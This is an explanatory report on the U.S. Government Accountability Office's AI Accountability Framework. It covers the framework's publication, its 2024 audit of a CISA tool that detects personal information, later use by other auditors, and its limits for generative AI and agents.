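Access matters because most of the procedures start with records that the audited organization keeps. Khakoo-Mausel defended this reliance on records by arguing that people can re-create what an agency is doing with a traditional, static model but not with AI, and that auditors therefore need documentation to judge whether a system is reliable and appropriate.

Two of the forum's participants, Raji and Daniel Ho, later co-wrote *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which made a broader case for access by comparing audits in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health care. All the audit systems it surveyed gave auditors some way to reach confidential information, such as by entering a facility to inspect the premises and records. Outsiders trying to examine AI products had found access much harder to get. Public bodies had also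 missed problems. NIST regularly tested facial recognition software, but according to Raji and colleagues it failed to measure differences between demographic groups until outside researchers had done so. The Food and Drug Administration largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks for medical devices that use AI.

They were mainly concerned about laws that leave audits to companies or the consultants they pay. GAO does not have that conflict of interest, because it works for Congress. But an independent auditor can still be misled by an incomplete file, and the examples of NIST and the Food and Drug Administration suggest that public bodies need to choose their own tests.

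The framework provides for some direct testing of components and training data. Under practice 3.3, auditors collect models and code and run test cases through them, and under practice 2.2 they do their own statistical analysis of training data. For the system as a whole, though, auditors mostly review the organization's tests and recorded results, even when they are looking for bias. This is a weakness because people are affected by the whole system. If an organization has never compared results between groups, the auditor may have to make the comparison from scratch, with whatever access the contract allows.

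An auditor can learn from records what an agency knew and decided about a version of a system it no longer runs, which no test of the current model can reveal. But the auditor often has to test the system to find out whether the records are accurate.

### Publication

In spring 2021 Ariga began to announce the framework in public. At a data conference, he said GAO hoped to publish it by the end of June, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. He called the framework a first step and not an "end-all be-all". He also said GAO should work out how to audit other agencies' AI before requests from Congress arrived.

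GAO published the framework on June 30, 2021. Some early coverage simply repeated GAO's description of the method, and Smith, a MeriTalk reporter, quoted the two-source rule without asking what it could prove. Ariga told FedScoop that week that GAO was already conducting several audits involving AI, in national security, homeland security and justice.

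## How the framework has been used and tested since 2021

On August 26, 2021, eight weeks after publication, the team's analyst-in-charge emailed NIST, which was preparing its own AI Risk Management Framework. In the email, *Recent GAO AI Accountability Framework* (Mayo, 2021), he explained that GAO had designed its framework for federal program managers who oversee AI systems and third-party auditors who assess them. He had heard about the NIST project from a colleague and wanted to be sure NIST knew of GAO's work. This is a little odd, because Elham Tabassi, who led the NIST project, had taken part in the forum, and GAO had sent the draft to every participant. The email shows that GAO wanted NIST to notice its framework, but it doesn't show that NIST borrowed from it.

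NIST published its framework in January 2023. It is voluntary guidance for organizations on managing the risks of the AI they build or use, and they can follow it without being audited. GAO's framework covers many of the same topics but adds steps for an outsider to judge whether the organization did what it should have. Neither document sets an acceptable level of risk or error.

Many officials have mentioned the framework since 2021, but fewer have used it as audit criteria. Agencies that changed their practices as a result are even harder to find.

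### Ariga's warning about staff

Taka Ariga presented the framework to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on May 16, 2023. He argued in his written testimony for GAO that auditors needed a blueprint for evaluating AI, but that it was more important for organizations to understand how others would evaluate their systems.

Much of the testimony was about staffing. Ariga warned that the government faced a "severe shortage of digital expertise", including in AI. He drew on a roundtable GAO held in October 2021. One participant's agency had more than 2,000 open positions requiring digital skills. Participants said that federal pay could not compete with the private sector and that many candidates would not wait out the hiring process. They also discussed a service academy for digital staff, similar to the military academies.

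The shortage makes the practices hard to carry out, because an agency can't set sensible limits for drift or question a vendor's test results if nobody on its staff understands them.

Later findings support his view. In March 2026, GAO reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had no workforce plan for AI while its funding and staffing were uncertain. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026. The Defense Department reported 378 uses of AI that month.

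These two audits are weaker evidence about the framework. GAO compared the IRS's efforts with law, policy, government-wide guidance and "leading practices", a phrase that could cover the framework but also many other documents. GAO's October 2026 report on the Defense Department responded to a Senate request to review how the department was implementing its own guidance on responsible AI.

### An audit of a Homeland Security tool

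GAO used the framework as criteria in its February 2024 report on AI for cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). GAO began the audit in September 2022 on the Comptroller General's own authority and finished it about 17 months later.

The auditors started from the public inventory of AI uses that DHS had published in 2022. It listed 21 uses, two of them for cybersecurity. Both belonged to a service run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, that shares information about cyber threats between government and companies.

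In July 2023, after interviews and document requests, CISA staff told the auditors that one of the two tools, which attaches confidence scores to threat information, was not AI. The DHS office that compiled the inventory said it had included the tool because it met the broad definition in Executive Order 13960, and the tool was still on the public list that November. GAO dropped it from the rest of the audit and recommended that DHS verify the inventory's entries. GAO had deliberately left AI undefined in the framework, so the framework was little help with this dispute.

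The remaining tool looks for personal information, such as names and email addresses, in the threat reports that participants submit. It flags possible cases for an analyst, who removes anything not directly related to the threat. GAO chose 11 of the framework's 31 practices because they covered all four principles, suited an early stage of AI adoption and were highly relevant to the tool. It then took questions from the framework for each practice and rated CISA on how fully its evidence answered them.

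| Principle | Practice | Implemented | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Clear goals | Mostly | No metrics for timeliness, one of the tool's goals |
| Governance | Roles and responsibilities | Partially | Only general roles, and only for one subdivision |
| Governance | Stakeholder involvement | Fully | CISA consulted agencies, companies and civil liberties groups |
| Governance | Specifications | Fully | CISA documented them and tied them to its goals |
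| Governance | Compliance | Fully | CISA considered the relevant laws and reviewed changes |
| Data | Sources | Not at all | No record of the data used in development |
| Data | Reliability | Not at all | No known assessment |
| Performance | Component documentation | Mostly | No proof that CISA had optimized the settings |
| Performance | System documentation | Minimally | No documented test methods from before deployment |
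| Performance | Human supervision | Fully | Written procedures for analysts |
| Monitoring | Planning | Partially | The plan for the larger service did not cover the tool |

GAO's criteria also came from NIST guidance, executive orders and guidance from the White House budget office. The ratings are fairly coarse. For example, GAO selected only one question for each of the two data practices, which left little room for a middle rating.

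The findings about data were the most serious. CISA officials could not say for certain what data the developers had used, though they thought it might have included made-up names, email addresses and Social Security numbers. The people involved were no longer available, and CISA kept records for three years, while the tool dated from 2015.

CISA gave the auditors five test reports and seven "tickets" recording changes, but most of the testing concerned the larger service. Only two reports dealt with the tool. One covered the human review step, and the other recorded performance tests that CISA ran after the 2018 version was in use. CISA also supplied screenshots showing that more memory had made processing faster, but GAO could not verify that they came from an effort to optimize the tool.

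Farahnaaz Khakoo-Mausel had called documentation the key method for auditing AI, and the audit shows both the usefulness and the limits of that approach. GAO established that CISA could not show its data were reliable, which is a failure of accountability, but GAO did not establish that the data were bad or that the tool worked poorly. The auditors reviewed documents and interviewed officials, and they report no tests of their own on the tool. Practice 3.3, under which auditors run test cases through a model, was not among the 11.

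GAO also did not select any of the practices on bias or drift. A tool that looks for names could well miss unfamiliar names more often than common ones, and GAO would not have detected this in this audit.

An agency can also do well on a practice while leaving an important question unanswered. CISA staff at first checked every submission that might contain personal information. When there were too many to check, CISA changed the rules so that the tool sent a submission for review only if it contained more than one type of personal information. CISA documented that changes to the rules had reduced false alarms, but a submission containing only a person's name could presumably now get through without review. GAO gives no figure for what the tool missed. It rated human supervision as fully implemented because CISA had considered how much human involvement the tool needed and written procedures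 for it.

### How Homeland Security responded

A senior DHS official told the auditors that existing acquisition processes had not required this level of documentation, and that CISA had developed the tool before there was federal guidance on AI. The complaint is reasonable, because GAO published its criteria six years after the tool's first version. GAO replied that CISA had updated the tool as recently as May 2022 and that the department's own 2020 AI strategy called for continual validation. The reply is convincing on testing and monitoring but less so on the original data, which CISA had used long before the criteria or the strategy existed.

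The reply also shows how GAO compensates for a weakness of the framework, which is that agencies have no legal duty to follow it. Where it could, GAO paired a practice from the framework with a rule that bound DHS or one that DHS had adopted itself. For roles and responsibilities, for example, it also cited Executive Order 13960.

DHS agreed with all eight recommendations, one on the inventory and one for each of the seven practices that CISA had not fully implemented. It promised new metrics, a document defining roles, test plans and a monitoring schedule for the tool. GAO lists all eight recommendations as open on its page for the report. It closes a recommendation only after confirming what the agency has done, so CISA may have completed some of the work, but the only result of the audit that can be shown is DHS's agreement.

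CISA may be unable to carry out one recommendation as written. DHS agreed that CISA would document the sources of the development data, but CISA officials had already said they no longer had access to the data, and neither GAO nor DHS explained how CISA would document the sources without it. Rebuilding or retesting the tool with data of known origin might be a better use of CISA's time.

GAO can't audit every AI system this closely. The audit took 17 months and covered only part of one inventory and a single tool. The Department of Veterans Affairs alone reported 229 uses of AI in 2024, up from 40 the year before, according to Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*. Most systems will get this kind of scrutiny only if agencies and other auditors adopt the practices themselves.

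### Other auditors

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, appears to have done so. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) concerns models that help choose which tax returns the IRS examines. The results of those examinations are an obvious way to test whether a model chooses well. TIGTA wrote that failing to evaluate performance results was contrary to "federal AI key practices" for accountability and responsible use. GAO describes its framework in very similar terms, so GAO is probably the source.

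TIGTA recommended that the IRS use examination results to monitor and refine its models, and that it set up a measurement plan to check for expected benefits and correct model drift. The IRS agreed to both, subject to staffing constraints. Both of Ariga's concerns apply here, because the agency needs staff to do the measurement that the auditor found missing.

The evidence from New York State is less clear. Two members of the state comptroller's audit staff had attended the forum. In January 2024, Ariga testified for GAO before a House committee that he had engaged with the state auditor's office "as it implemented" the framework. He did not say which audits he meant or which practices the office had used.

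The comptroller's office had published an audit of AI governance in New York City in 2023, covering agencies that included the police and the education department. It found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". In April 2025 the office reported that New York State's own central guidance on AI was inadequate. NYPPL's *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second in a series* (2025), a legal blog's summary of that audit, includes a warning from GAO about bias. The warning doesn't show that the office measured agencies against GAO's practices, so Ariga's remark remains the best evidence that the office used the framework, though he helped develop it.

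The city's response is better documented. In August 2026 the comptroller's office found that the city had only partially implemented each of the office's three 2023 recommendations. The city had developed definitions of AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks. But City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reported that the city had no complete inventory of AI tools and no formal process for handling the public's concerns. Some risk assessments were voluntary, and agencies reported their own tools. Smart Cities Dive added that the city had yet to finish procedures for ensuring data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias.

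Some of this is real change in how a government handles AI. Forum participants had asked for much of what is still missing, such as a way for people to complain. However, the city was responding to the state comptroller and its own council's laws, so any influence from GAO's framework was indirect.

### Generative AI and agents

The team designed the framework mainly for predictive machine learning. Generative AI came into wide use after late 2022, and GAO has continued to recommend the same practices. In September 2025 Harris, a GAO director, told a House subcommittee that the Department of Veterans Affairs could use the framework to help with its AI challenges. She described the same four principles and 31 practices but did not audit the department against them.

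The framework's general wording helps here, because any system needs clear goals and supervision. But some practices are much harder to follow with a purchased language model. CISA could not document the data behind a small tool of its own. An agency that buys a model trained on huge amounts of internet text depends on the vendor to know what the text included and to be willing to disclose it. Agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, raise further questions about what they may do without approval and what record they leave. Auditors can start from the practices on supervision and monitoring, but they will have to work out the specific questions themselves. Agencies already use such systems, and the AI uses at the Defense Department that GAO examined for its October 2026 report included agentic AI.

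NIST has gone further in this respect. As Harris noted, in July 2024 it published a document on risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

Ariga told the House committee in January 2024 that GAO's own Innovation Lab was also following the framework's principles in eight AI projects. Five involved large language models, and one of these was a tool for answering questions about GAO's published work. He said the experience would help GAO evaluate other agencies.

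GAO's *AI Strategy*, published in August 2026, lists the framework among the documents that guide GAO's own use of AI. In it, GAO promises to hold itself to the standards it applies to the agencies it audits. The strategy also requires staff to review AI-generated content before using it in audit work, ground it in verifiable sources, and disclose its use. These rules address the danger of fluent but false text more directly than practices written for predictive models do. They apply only inside GAO, though they would make sensible audit criteria elsewhere.

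The strategy also shows that GAO has found some of its own advice hard to follow. In August 2026, GAO still planned to create a system for documenting where the data in its AI projects came from, and it rated its work on data and infrastructure as exploratory and early-stage. Individual projects may have kept good records without such a system, but GAO had given CISA its lowest rating on a similar practice two and a half years earlier.

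### After Ariga

Ariga left GAO in 2024 to become chief data officer at the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. By then, people who had not signed the framework were also using it. Candice Wright, from the science and technology team, and Kevin Walsh, from the information technology and cybersecurity team, led the DHS audit. Harris, who presented the practices to Congress in 2025, also works on information technology and cybersecurity.

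It is less clear who would update the framework. The 2026 strategy makes an AI Council, led jointly by the chief technology officer and the chief scientist, the main overseer of GAO's own use of AI. Maintaining criteria for auditing others is a different job. GAO plans to review the strategy at least once a year, but it still links to the June 2021 edition of the framework.
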